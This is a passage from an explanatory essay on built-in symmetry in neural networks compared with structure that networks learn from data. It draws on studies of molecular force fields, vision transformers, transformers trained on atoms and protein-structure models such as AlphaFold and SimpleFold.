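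In both studies, the equivariant network gained much more from additional training data than the unconstrained one did, but the results for model size differed. Extra parameters helped eSEN far more than they helped the unconstrained network. In the collision study, they helped the equivariant network much less than the plain one, which cancelled out the gain from data. The best use of ten times the compute would be to make the plain collision network about twice as large and train it on five times as much data. For the equivariant network, it would be roughly the reverse.

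Brehmer and colleagues suggest a reason. Their equivariant architecture can express free flight and falling with very few parameters, so even a small network predicts them well. Reducing the error further requires calculating exactly when and where two surfaces touch, which takes a lot of ordinary computation that the built-in geometry doesn't provide. With atoms, the difficult part is itself geometric, because the force on an atom depends on the detailed arrangement of its neighbours, which eSEN's tensors describe. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

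The networks also differ in which geometric quantities they can represent. Under rotation, the 16-dimensional objects in the Geometric Algebra Transformer decompose into scalars and vectors, so they contain nothing above order 1. EGNN has the same limit, and its exponent was only modestly higher than the unconstrained network's. The confidence intervals in the collision study are wide enough to include a modest difference in either direction, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

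Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude from the force-field result that symmetry matters more at larger scales. But the exponents of EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN range from 0.173 to 0.403, even though all three respect rotations. eSEN's exponent also rose when the researchers increased the highest order of its tensors from 2 to 4, which adds detail but no further symmetry. Most of the growing advantage therefore seems to come from a richer representation of geometry, and only a small part from the symmetry constraint, which restricts what the network can learn. The richer representation is still a success for hand design, since devising those tensors took people who understood the mathematics of rotations.

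### Why counting dimensions does not explain the result

Rotational symmetry doesn't lower the dimension of the problem enough to explain eSEN's exponent of 0.403, though the theorem of Tahmasebi and Jegelka seems to offer that as a simpler explanation. A molecule with 27 atoms has 81 coordinates. All four networks already ignore shifts of the whole molecule, which removes three coordinates and leaves 78. Rotations in space also form a three-dimensional group, so ignoring them leaves 75. In a well-known theory of scaling laws by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension of the data, so going from 78 dimensions to 75 would raise it by only 4%, from 0.142 to about 0.148.

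Subtracting three dimensions could raise the exponent from 0.142 to 0.403 only if the data had fewer than five dimensions to begin with. Molecules may vary in far fewer than 78 ways, because chemical bonds hold the atoms in place, and subtracting three would then make a bigger difference. But fewer than five is hard to believe for 34 million different molecules. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out the mismatch between the number of coordinates and the three dimensions of the rotation group, and call for a theory that explains their result.

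Part of the explanation may be that networks of this kind respect rotations locally. Lippmann and Hamprecht illustrate this with a molecule that contains the same fragment twice, one copy turned by 180 degrees. However the whole molecule is turned, the two fragments point in different directions, so an ordinary network has to learn to recognise them separately. A locally equivariant network processes both in the same way and can apply what it learns from one to the other. A molecule with 27 atoms has 27 overlapping neighbourhoods, each with its own orientation, so the benefit could be much larger than three dimensions would suggest. This would also explain why augmentation, which turns the whole molecule at once, left the exponent unchanged. Local symmetry can't be the full explanation, though, because EGNN has it too and gained little.

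### A plain transformer and its equivariant version

A more recent comparison does include a working plain transformer. In *Zatom-1*, Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026) trained one to generate molecules and crystalline materials by starting from random atoms and removing the noise in small steps. It learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. In an appendix, they describe an equivariant counterpart, Platom-1, which keeps 12 versions of each internal feature, one for each rotation that leaves a tetrahedron looking the same. Its layers share their weights across these versions, so turning the molecule by one of the 12 rotations only reorders them. Platom-1 still depends on augmentation for all other rotations.

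Morehead and colleagues trained both networks on QM9, a collection of 130,000 small molecules, and checked how many of the molecules the networks generated were chemically valid.

| Network | Parameters | Training data | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zatom-1 | 80 million | molecules | 92.88% |
| Platom-1 | 23 million | molecules | 95.20% |
| Zatom-1 | 80 million | molecules and materials | 94.94% |
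| Zatom-1, largest version | 300 million | molecules and materials | 95.19% |

On the same data, the equivariant version did better than the plain one with less than a third of the parameters. It also reached its best result after 249 passes through the data, compared with 399 for the plain version. Morehead and colleagues present this as evidence against a growing consensus that equivariant models are slower, harder to train and generally worse.

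The advantage is less clear in terms of compute. Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but not the number of operations, and each pass takes Platom-1 about 3.5 times as much compute. Even with fewer passes, it used a little over twice as much in total. The largest Zatom-1 needs about as much compute per pass as Platom-1 and produced practically the same share of valid molecules. That Zatom-1 had also trained on materials, which probably helped, since the additional data clearly improved the 80-million-parameter version. The comparison shows that built-in symmetry reduces the parameters and passes through the data needed, but not that it reduces compute.

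Platom-1 failed to converge when the team tried to train it on both kinds of data, so it could not benefit from the materials. Zatom-1 describes a crystal by the side lengths and angles of its repeating cell and by the atoms' positions as fractions of that cell. These numbers stay the same when the crystal rotates, so Platom-1 treats them as quantities without direction, and its layers don't get the geometry they need. The plain transformer learned from both encodings without any change. Morehead and colleagues expect that a common encoding would fix the problem, which may be a minor engineering issue. Still, it illustrates a general risk of hand-designed modules. They can fail on inputs their designers did not plan for, which matters for a general reasoner because it has to combine many kinds of input.

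### What exact symmetry costs

Platom-1's extra compute is typical. Lippmann and Hamprecht explain that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large matrices, while equivariant networks need specialised operations that don't fit this pattern well. With tensors up to order 4, each feature takes 25 numbers (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9) instead of one, and combining two such features involves a long sum over pairs of components. eSEN avoids most of this work by rotating the coordinates before two atoms exchange a message, so that the line between them always points the same way and most of the terms are zero. The extra compute can therefore be reduced, but this takes further research that is useful only for rotations.

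A designer can avoid tensors by using a finite set of rotations, as in Platom-1, but there are few sets to choose from. Apart from rotations around a single axis and half-turns that flip it over, the only finite sets that are closed under combination are the rotations of the regular solids, with 12, 24 or 60 members. Another method is to rotate every molecule to a standard pose and pass it to an ordinary network. This gives exact symmetry with no special layers, but the standard pose can be unstable. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of an almost perfect sphere with one tiny dent. The dent determines the pose, so replacing it with one elsewhere barely changes the shape but can change the pose completely. The network's prediction may then jump, which is a problem when simulating smooth motion.

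Equivariant networks can also be difficult to train. Researchers have less experience initialising and tuning them, and Lippmann and Hamprecht note that developers' time is often a tighter constraint than compute. Partly for these reasons, several teams, including the developers of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, have relaxed or dropped the symmetry.

It is hard to tell whether they gave up much accuracy. In some experiments that Lippmann and Hamprecht cite, several of them from their own group, networks with built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased, but augmentation was more accurate when data were scarce. This is the reverse of the usual advice, including Max Welling's, that built-in symmetry helps most with little data. But it fits the force-field study, where a larger exponent matters more as the system grows. The evidence is mixed enough to justify Lippmann and Hamprecht's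 conclusion that it is unhelpful either to insist on exact symmetry everywhere or to reject it everywhere.

Exact symmetry has an advantage at any scale because it holds for every input, whereas a symmetry learned from rotated examples isn't guaranteed to hold even approximately for molecules unlike those in the training data.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

As Welling warned, assuming a symmetry that is slightly false limits a model's performance. In Elesedy and Zaidi's terms, a symmetric model can't represent the part of the true relation that breaks the symmetry, so with enough data an ordinary model outperforms it.

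Suppose the object in the earlier example of forces and accelerations responds slightly differently in different directions, and the noise variance is 1. The symmetric model can't represent this difference, which adds 0.01 to its squared error. The ordinary model avoids this error, but noise adds 8/(n − 4) more to its squared error than to the symmetric model's, where n is the number of examples. With 104 examples that is 0.08, so the symmetric model is still more accurate. The two models are equally accurate at 804 examples, and beyond that the ordinary one is better. In a deep network the break-even point would be different, but it would exist for the same reason, as long as the ordinary network keeps improving. A successful test with a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that an assumption will still help at a much larger scale.

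A designer can sometimes make an approximate symmetry exact by adding the missing cause to the input. Falling objects do not behave the same way in every orientation, because gravity pulls them down. Brehmer and colleagues therefore gave the network the direction of gravity and rotated it together with the scene. Without that input, the equivariant network could not have predicted which way things fall. A plain network trained with augmentation would have had the same problem if the randomly rotated scenes also omitted the direction of gravity. A plain network trained on the original scenes, in which gravity always points the same way, could have learned the direction from the data.

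## What structure does a general network find by itself?

A plain network can, for example, learn the direction of gravity from its data without a designer's help. Results from image recognition and chemistry show more fully what general networks learn this way and how much data they need.

### Learning that neighbouring pixels belong together

For almost a decade, convolutional networks dominated image recognition. In 2020, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that an almost unmodified transformer could replace them. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and treats the vectors like words in a sentence. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a list of 196 patches. When training starts, nothing in the network encodes that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

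Trained on 1.3 million images, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With training samples from a larger collection, it was much worse than convolutional networks at 9 million images but better at 90 million or more. With the full collection of about 300 million, it needed a quarter to half as much compute as they did to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids that began with convolutional layers did slightly better than plain transformers when compute was limited, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

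The trained network had learned how the image patches were arranged in a grid. Nearby patches had similar position codes, and so did patches in the same row or column. Hand-designed two-dimensional codes did not significantly improve results, although better position codes had clearly helped in chess. In the lowest layers, some attention heads attended only to nearby patches, much as convolutional filters do, while others attended to most of the image.

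This locality seems to depend on the amount of data. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared large vision transformers trained on 300 million images with the same architectures trained on 1.3 million. With the smaller dataset, the early layers never learned to attend locally, and the networks were much less accurate. Raghu and colleagues infer that local processing is important for recognising images, which is plausible, but the shortage of data could have caused both problems separately.

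There is little evidence that convolution becomes a handicap at scale, though many researchers concluded that it does. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. Their best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test. The best vision transformer they compared it with reached 90.45%, but would have needed about two and a half times the compute on the same chips. Smaller vision transformers came close to 90.4% with roughly equal compute. Smith and colleagues consider this further support for the bitter lesson, because data and compute mattered far more than the choice between two sensible designs. The assumption built into convolution also did no measurable harm.

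Convolution still helps when training data is scarce. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 vision networks trained from scratch, on only 1,920 pairs of images, to find trees in computer-generated forest scenes and estimate their distance. Convolutional and hybrid networks did best, while three of the four plain vision transformers labelled almost everything as tree. The smallest of the four avoided this failure, and the two largest did worst. But 22 of the other 60 networks failed in the same way, and the test images showed only five scenes, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

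Large projects now use both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family that includes both, distilled from one model with 7 billion parameters. That model is a vision transformer trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection in Edge AI Sensing* (2026), and the convolutional versions are meant for small devices.

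### A language-model architecture trained on molecules

The forces between atoms are less obvious than the relation between neighbouring pixels, but physicists understand them well enough to check what a network has learned. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) built the unmodified transformer for atomic coordinates mentioned earlier, and in 2026 they revised their paper under the title *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They used the architecture of Meta's language model Llama 2, without its position codes. They trained the network on 4 million structures from OMol25, a public collection of molecules with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. It first learned to predict positions, forces and energies one token at a time, as a language model predicts words, and then to output energies and forces directly as numbers. "Without physical priors"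 is a slight exaggeration, because the researchers randomly rotated the training molecules.

In each attention layer, an atom's attention weights over all the tokens add up to one. Kreiman and colleagues plotted the average weight between two atoms against their distance r. In the early layers it falls roughly as 1/r², so an atom twice as far away gets a quarter of the attention. In later layers it falls roughly as 1/r. Electrostatic force also falls as 1/r², and electrostatic energy as 1/r. Attention in the early layers also drops off at 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is where designers of graph-based models usually put their cutoff.

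The network's internal codes for the chemical elements show some of the order of the periodic table. The noble gases form a cluster, and the alkali metals line up by period. Individual attention heads are more varied than the averages. One attends almost entirely to the nearest atom, another attends most to the fourth nearest, and a third attends more to atoms that are further away. Kreiman and colleagues point out that a designer would be unlikely to think of these patterns in advance.

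What the network learned also depended on what varied in the data. It gave almost no attention to the token for spin, a magnetic property of the electrons, probably because high-spin molecules were very rare in the training set.

A separate experiment used artificial energies, for which the researchers knew the right answer. They kept real molecular shapes but defined the energy as a sum over pairs of atoms:

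E = Σ 1/r^α

with α equal to 1, 2 or 4. They trained a transformer on each version and fitted an exponent to its attention weights. Even with small models and little data, the fitted exponents tracked the true ones with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because there were only three true exponents and a network that learned exactly half of each would also score a perfect 1. The fitted values were well off at first. They moved closer to the true ones as the researchers increased the data and the model size, though they stayed slightly too low, especially for the largest exponent. This improvement is better evidence that attention can learn the law behind the data.

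### Equal compute against a physics-based network

Kreiman and colleagues also trained a billion-parameter transformer and compared it with a small version of eSEN, the equivariant network with the steepest scaling curve in the force-field study. Both used the same training data and roughly the same compute, and the test molecules had compositions absent from the training set. The errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), a unit of energy.

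| | eSEN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | about 10^20 | 8.5 × 10^19 |
| Average energy error (meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Average force error (meV per ångström) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time for one prediction on 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher. The transformer has far more parameters but runs faster, because eSEN uses each parameter many times per prediction and eSEN's operations are less suited to graphics processors.

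The force error is a weakness because forces determine how atoms move in a simulation. In simulations of ten molecules over 100 trillionths of a second, the transformer still reproduced the distances between atoms more closely than eSEN did, although the reference was a larger neural network, not an experiment. Energy should stay constant in an isolated molecule, but predicting forces directly doesn't guarantee this, and the transformer's energy drifted. Fine-tuning the network to calculate forces from the slope of its predicted energy, which builds in some physics, stopped the drift but made training less stable.

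The experiment shows that a general architecture can reach useful accuracy on this problem without a graph or equivariant layers, but not that it has caught up for good. The comparison provides little evidence about which design improves faster, because an eSEN with 6 million parameters is probably much too small to make the best use of 10^20 FLOPs. The transformer may also have room to improve, because its validation error was still falling predictably as it grew to a billion parameters.

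### Does the network understand electrostatics?

Attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a network computes, so the attention curves are only suggestive. A layer's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so an atom with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. The curves also average over many heads, some of which behave quite differently. A weight that falls as 1/r² need not represent a force, because nearby atoms matter more for almost any chemical question. A network that did not represent charge would probably also develop weights that fall with distance.

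Kreiman and colleagues found some evidence of a closer link to physics. For each atom, they measured the radius that contains 90% of its attention and compared it with two quantities from the quantum-mechanical calculations. In early layers, the radius is nearly the same for all atoms and matches the short range over which atoms share electrons. In later layers, it grows for isolated atoms and matches the longer range of electrostatic interactions. They describe this as an adaptive cutoff, which a fixed-radius graph can't provide.

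But a fixed rule could produce the same growth. Suppose attention always falls as exactly 1/r, and every distance from an atom doubles. All the raw scores halve, but the final weights stay the same because they must sum to one, so the radius containing 90% of them doubles. The growing radius is therefore what one would expect if the later layers used a fixed 1/r law. This behaviour is still useful, but it doesn't show that the network has learned when to attend to more distant atoms.

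Kreiman and colleagues also show that attention could represent such laws in principle. A query and a key can be set up so that their product is −σr², where σ is a positive constant. Attention turns this score into a bell-shaped curve, e^(−σr²), and several heads with different values of σ can add up to a good approximation of a power law:

1/r^α ≈ Σ_h w_h e^(−σ_h r²)

where w_h is the weight of head h. They offer this as an intuition, not as a description of their trained network. A direct test would be to change the weights of particular heads and see whether the predicted forces change as electrostatics implies. Without such interventions, the safest conclusion is that the network found which atoms matter at which distances, a large part of what designers would otherwise build in.

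Researchers also compare a network's internals with cutoffs, force laws and the periodic table because they already know about these, so they mostly find what people already know. An argument for superhuman intuition needs representations better than human ones. The unusual attention heads are the most interesting candidates, but their existence alone doesn't show that they help or that they encode anything chemists have missed.

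### Some symmetries are easier to learn than others

Molecules have symmetries that might happen to suit transformers. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which symmetries a transformer learns easily. They trained a very small one on point clouds, which are sets of points that trace an object's shape. It had two layers with one attention head each, and about 51,000 parameters. Each training object came with a limited number of transformed copies. They then measured how accurately the network classified newly transformed objects and how much its predictions changed under the transformation.

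One dataset in the study has five kinds of shape: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. A stretched or slanted ring is still a ring, so every transformation in the study preserves the right answer. The network needed only a few copies to learn rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of size, all of which preserve angles. Even with many copies, it was much worse at learning stretches and shears. A shear turns a square into a slanted parallelogram.

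A second dataset, of everyday objects in ten categories, showed finer differences. Shifts and changes of size were easiest, rotations took more copies, and combinations, such as a rotation together with a shift, were harder still. This seems odd at first, because a network whose answer never changes under either a rotation or a shift can't change its answer when both happen.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, a network that learns each symmetry only approximately accumulates errors when several transformations occur together. Second, the same few components must satisfy several conditions at once. Third, combinations are harder to cover with examples. Rotations in space vary in three independent ways, and so do shifts, so together they vary in six. Sixteen evenly spread copies give about 2.5 settings per direction in three dimensions but only 1.6 in six. Adding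 more attention heads helped only a little, and different heads did not specialize in different symmetries.

To check whether the transformer had simply memorised the range of transformations it had seen, the researchers tested it on larger ones. They trained it on rotations of up to 90 degrees and tested it on rotations of 90 to 180 degrees. For shifts, the training range was up to 1.5 units and the test range 1.5 to 3. For enlargements, the ranges were up to 1.5 times and 1.5 to 2 times. The transformer largely kept its accuracy, although it was least reliable on shifts. On rotations, it came close to PointNet, a network for point clouds with special modules that learn to align each object. A simpler network that processes every point separately and then adds up the results did far worse, so comparing points with one another seems to help.

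### How attention handles a rotation

A transformer's attention scores are already close to the quantities that stay the same when an object turns. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and both are learned linear functions of the input. If the inputs are the positions x_i and x_j of two points, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ B x_j / √d

where B is a matrix that combines the query and key weights. If B multiplies every vector by the same constant, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two positions, which depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. A rotation changes neither.

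The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1. A quarter-turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and leaves the inner product unchanged. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first moves the original points to (1, 0) and (2, 1), which raises the inner product to 2. In three dimensions, the only B that keeps the scores fixed under every shear is one that makes them all zero. This is probably a large part of why shears were so hard for the network.

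Inner products are also enough for the task. By a classical theorem, any polynomial function of the points that rotations and reflections leave unchanged can be written in terms of their inner products. The scores can also shift, as long as all of one point's scores shift by the same amount, because its attention weights depend only on the differences between them.

As this explanation predicts, the trained network's attention weights barely changed when an object turned. It handled shifts differently. The first layer concentrated its attention on a single landmark point and, in effect, subtracted that point from the others, leaving relative positions, which engineers often supply by hand. This subtraction requires the connection that carries a layer's input around the attention step. When the researchers removed that connection from a simplified network, the network could no longer both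 ignore shifts and classify shapes well. For changes of size, the trained network relied on a standard component that rescales each vector.

These solutions are approximate. In another experiment, the network predicted which way each part of a surface faces, so its output had to turn with the object. Exact symmetry under every rotation would have required a very simple form for the matrix that produces the value vectors. The learned matrix didn't have that form, so the symmetry held only approximately, for objects like those in the training data.

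### A general architecture has preferences too

The transformer therefore has an inductive bias towards rotations, shifts and changes of size. Its inventors did not intend this, since they designed it for machine translation, where rotating a sentence has no meaning. Molecules, proteins and materials have the symmetries that the transformer learns most easily, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues think this may partly explain its recent success with them. That success is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a plain transformer would do as well in a domain with a different structure, particularly one that nobody understands well enough to check whether its structure matches the transformer's bias.

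Similar preferences appear in PET, a transformer-based model that researchers use for real simulations. PET receives the distances and directions between atoms but has no built-in rotational symmetry. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that before any training, its outputs hardly changed when a molecule turned, which is right for energy but wrong for forces. The predicted forces kept behaving this way for about the first 20 of 2,000 passes through the data, then quite suddenly began turning with the molecule. A more complicated part of the stress, which describes how a material responds to deformation, took about 200 passes.

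By the end of training, the typical error from imperfect symmetry was 10% of the model's total error for energies and 31% for forces. An audit of many such models, *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), gave networks with built-in rotational symmetry scores above 0.98 out of 1 and unconstrained ones, including PET, scores near zero. The two results are compatible if the audit requires near-exact symmetry, since Domina and colleagues compare the violation with the model's other errors. As a compromise, Domina and colleagues recommend keeping the general architecture and adding only the few constraints that this kind of diagnosis shows to be necessary.

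The ranking of symmetries by Santos-Escriche and colleagues is less certain for large models. Their network is about 20,000 times smaller than the billion-parameter molecular transformer, and most of their tests used clean point clouds. The main results held for small molecules and several position codes, but the researchers leave larger datasets and direct tests of the mechanisms to future work. The ranking also measures how much data a small network needs, not the limits of what a transformer can learn, so a larger one with far more examples might master shears too, just as vision transformers learned locality once they had enough images.

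## Why did protein-structure models drop some built-in modules and keep others?

In 2024, AlphaFold 3 dropped the rotational symmetry built into the earlier network and was trained on randomly rotated structures instead. It kept another hand-designed part of the earlier system almost unchanged, a large table that describes how each part of a protein relates to every other part. Protein models are therefore a good case for studying which built-in knowledge engineers drop when they can and which they keep.

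A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take years. By 2021 researchers knew the sequences of billions of proteins but had determined the shapes of only about 100,000. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shape from the sequence. In CASP14, a blind test on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet made public, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry's median error was 2.8 ångströms. Nobody can judge a fold that precisely by reading a sequence, so the program is clearly better than human intuition, although it normally runs its network several times per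 protein rather than in a single pass.

### What DeepMind built into AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the protein's, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up residue by residue in a *multiple sequence alignment*. If two residues touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together over evolutionary time, which suggests that they are close in space even if they are far apart along the chain. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences but improves little beyond 100. They suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but not to refine it.

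AlphaFold 2 collects these clues in the *pair representation*, a table with one row and one column for every residue. Each cell holds a vector that describes the relation between two residues, so the table for a protein of 300 residues has 90,000 cells. AlphaFold 2 keeps this table and improves it over 48 blocks of layers. An ordinary transformer also compares every pair in every layer, but it discards the resulting attention weights after one use.

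Such a table can contradict itself. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart, because no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. A table that puts them 20 apart describes no possible shape. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates each pair by way of triangles. In *triangle multiplication*, the update for residues i and j is

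u_ij = Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk

where the network computes the vectors a_ik and b_jk from the cells for the other two sides, ⊙ multiplies them number by number, and the sum runs over every third residue k. In *triangle attention*, a pair attends to other pairs that share one of its residues, and the third side adjusts the attention weights.

The table doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality. AlQuraishi (2021), in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, points out that the geometry only determines which cells can easily exchange information. The network still has to learn how to use that information.

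The last part, the structure module, produces the atoms' positions. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation. Its attention layers compare points that keep a fixed place relative to each residue, so turning the whole protein changes none of the comparisons and the output turns with the protein, a property called exact equivariance. But the designers chose not to enforce the known fact that the residues form an unbroken chain. The module can pull the chain apart while it moves pieces into place, and a penalty late in training encourages it to close the gaps. Even a true fact can evidently get in the way if designers impose it as a hard rule. Enforcing the chain throughout would have excluded only wrong answers, but it would also have made the right ones harder to reach, because no piece could move without dragging its neighbours along.

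Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network and retrained it to find out which ones mattered, a test called an ablation. The network still predicted accurate structures with only one kind of triangle update, though it did better with both. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the paper before publication, was shocked that removing the equivariant attention hardly changed the accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 also has a step called recycling, in which it feeds its output back in and runs the whole network again, up to three more times. When Jumper and colleagues removed both recycling and the equivariant attention, accuracy fell considerably. Either one can apparently refine a rough structure without the other, so the earlier ablation shows that the equivariant attention is replaceable, not that it does nothing.

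### What AlphaFold 3 removed and kept

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended AlphaFold to DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. They replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly placed atoms and removes the noise step by step. The diffusion model works on raw coordinates, without rigid bodies or equivariant layers, and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

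The reasons for dropping AlphaFold 2's structure module were mostly practical. Removing most of the module's complexity had only a modest effect on accuracy. Its rigid bodies and bond angles suited amino acids, so other kinds of molecule would have needed a lot of special treatment. AlphaFold 2 also relied on carefully tuned penalties against impossible bond geometry, which the diffusion model did not need.

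The alignment lost most of its role too. Four small blocks now process it and pass information from it to the pair representation, and the network then discards the alignment. The pair representation still goes through 48 blocks, and Abramson and colleagues describe its processing as largely unchanged.

Dropping the old structure module caused some problems. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 2 learned the difference from its training objective. AlphaFold 3 generates several predictions per molecule, partly to make sure that one has the correct handedness. Its diffusion model also tended to predict compact structure in regions that have none. To correct this, its developers added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to show such regions as long, loose loops, as the earlier model does.

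AlphaFold 3 is more accurate than its predecessor on both single proteins and complexes, but too much else changed at once to isolate the effect of symmetry. I expect symmetry to matter less here.

Most of AlphaFold works on sequences and on relations between residues, which stay the same whichever way the protein faces. Only the last stage handles coordinates, so orientation can cause problems only there. Networks that predict the forces between atoms handle coordinates from the first layer onward, and building in richer geometry gave them a growing advantage.

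### Folding with a plain transformer

A team at Apple went further and removed the pair representation as well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, use standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, triangle updates or equivariant layers. During training they mix a known structure x with random noise ε,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε

and the network learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. To fold a new protein, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Random rotations of the training structures take the place of built-in symmetry. Some chemistry remains, since the network groups atoms by residue and receives a standard shape for each amino acid from a rule-based program.

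The table compares average scores for the largest version (3 billion parameters), AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. ESMFold replaced the alignment with a protein language model, a network that learns to fill in missing residues in sequences, but kept the pair representation. The TM-score measures the accuracy of the overall shape, and LDDT measures the accuracy of distances between nearby atoms. A perfect score is 1 on both.

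| Test and score | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP14, TM-score | 0.845 | 0.701 | 0.720 |
| CASP14, LDDT | 0.778 | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| CAMEO22, TM-score | 0.863 | 0.853 | 0.837 |
| CAMEO22, LDDT | 0.816 | 0.792 | 0.773 |

On CAMEO22, the easier test, SimpleFold trails both ESMFold and AlphaFold 2. On CASP14, the harder test, it is slightly ahead of ESMFold on average, although their median TM-scores are identical, and far behind AlphaFold 2. Increasing the model's size helped most on CASP14, where the TM-score rose from 0.611 with 100 million parameters to 0.720 with 3 billion. The largest model also had more training data, so the gain isn't due to size alone.

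The missing pair representation may not explain the whole deficit either. The CASP14 scores of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold fell to 0.740 and 0.627 when other researchers retrained the models to generate structures from noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tests favour models trained to give a single answer, because only one structure usually counts as correct.

A plain transformer has to learn how to measure distance, and Blopig's *Is attention all you need for protein folding?* explains why this is difficult. With standard position codes, attention compares two points roughly by adding the cosines of the differences in their three coordinates. For two points 0.3 units apart, the sum is about 2.955 whether they lie along an axis or along the diagonal of a cube. For points 3 units apart, it is 1.01 along an axis but −0.48 along the diagonal. The sum is therefore a good measure of short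 distances, but at longer distances it also depends on direction, and the network has to learn to correct for that.

Blopig guesses that transformers can learn which distant parts of a protein touch, but that fine detail will probably still need custom designs. SimpleFold's scores give this mixed support. On CAMEO22, its deficit is larger in LDDT, which measures local detail, but on CASP14, its lead over ESMFold is also larger in LDDT.

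### Did SimpleFold learn from scratch?

SimpleFold is weak evidence that a general network could have learned to fold proteins without the specialized models that came before it. Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million structures used to train its largest version, less than 2%, came from experiments. AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predicted the rest, and both have pair representations and triangle updates, so SimpleFold could copy what those modules helped to find. Even the final stage of training, on higher-quality data, used more predicted structures than measured ones.

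Its input sequence was also preprocessed by ESM2, a language model with 3 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 50 million protein sequences. That counts in favour of learned representations, since nobody designed ESM2's features by hand. But it also means the folding network didn't have to learn evolutionary correlations by itself.

In the closest thing to a fair test, Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter version of SimpleFold on experimental structures alone, and it did worse than versions that were also trained on predicted structures. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain transformer can carry out most of the computation, but not that it could have learned the computation from measurements alone.

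The chess transformer that learned from Stockfish remained weaker than Stockfish, but protein models show that this isn't inevitable. Jumper and colleagues used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments. The new network often had to reach the same answer as the first from fewer related sequences. It became considerably more accurate than a network trained on experiments alone. Training on a specialist model's predictions can evidently help when the new network has a harder task and some experimental data to correct it.

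### Making triangles cheaper

Other teams have kept the pair representation and tried to reduce the computation it requires. Triangle updates are computationally demanding because they combine each pair of residues with every other residue, so doubling a protein's length multiplies the work by eight.

Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues ran the most useful controlled comparison in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025). They trained three versions of Boltz-1, an open model descended from AlphaFold 3. One had the full set of pair operations, another had triangle multiplication but no attention in its main trunk, and the third replaced the trunk with a transformer that updates only the sequence. The large model without triangle attention matched the full version's accuracy in about two-thirds of the training time. The sequence-only transformer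 was less accurate at all three model sizes, given the same training time.

The difference was largest for antibodies bound to their targets. Both versions with triangle multiplication predicted 23% of 70 such complexes acceptably, while the transformer predicted 8%. RNA was an exception, where the transformer scored slightly higher (0.61 against 0.59 and 0.58), but that test had only 27 structures.

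*Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an operation called TriHyena that needs less computation. For residues i and j, it combines the table's entries for i and each third residue k, in both directions. It then passes the result to j through a learned filter that depends only on how far apart k and j are in the sequence. With TriHyena, doubling the sequence length multiplies the computation by a little over four. On one type of chip, it trained seven times as fast as triangle attention at a length of 2,048.

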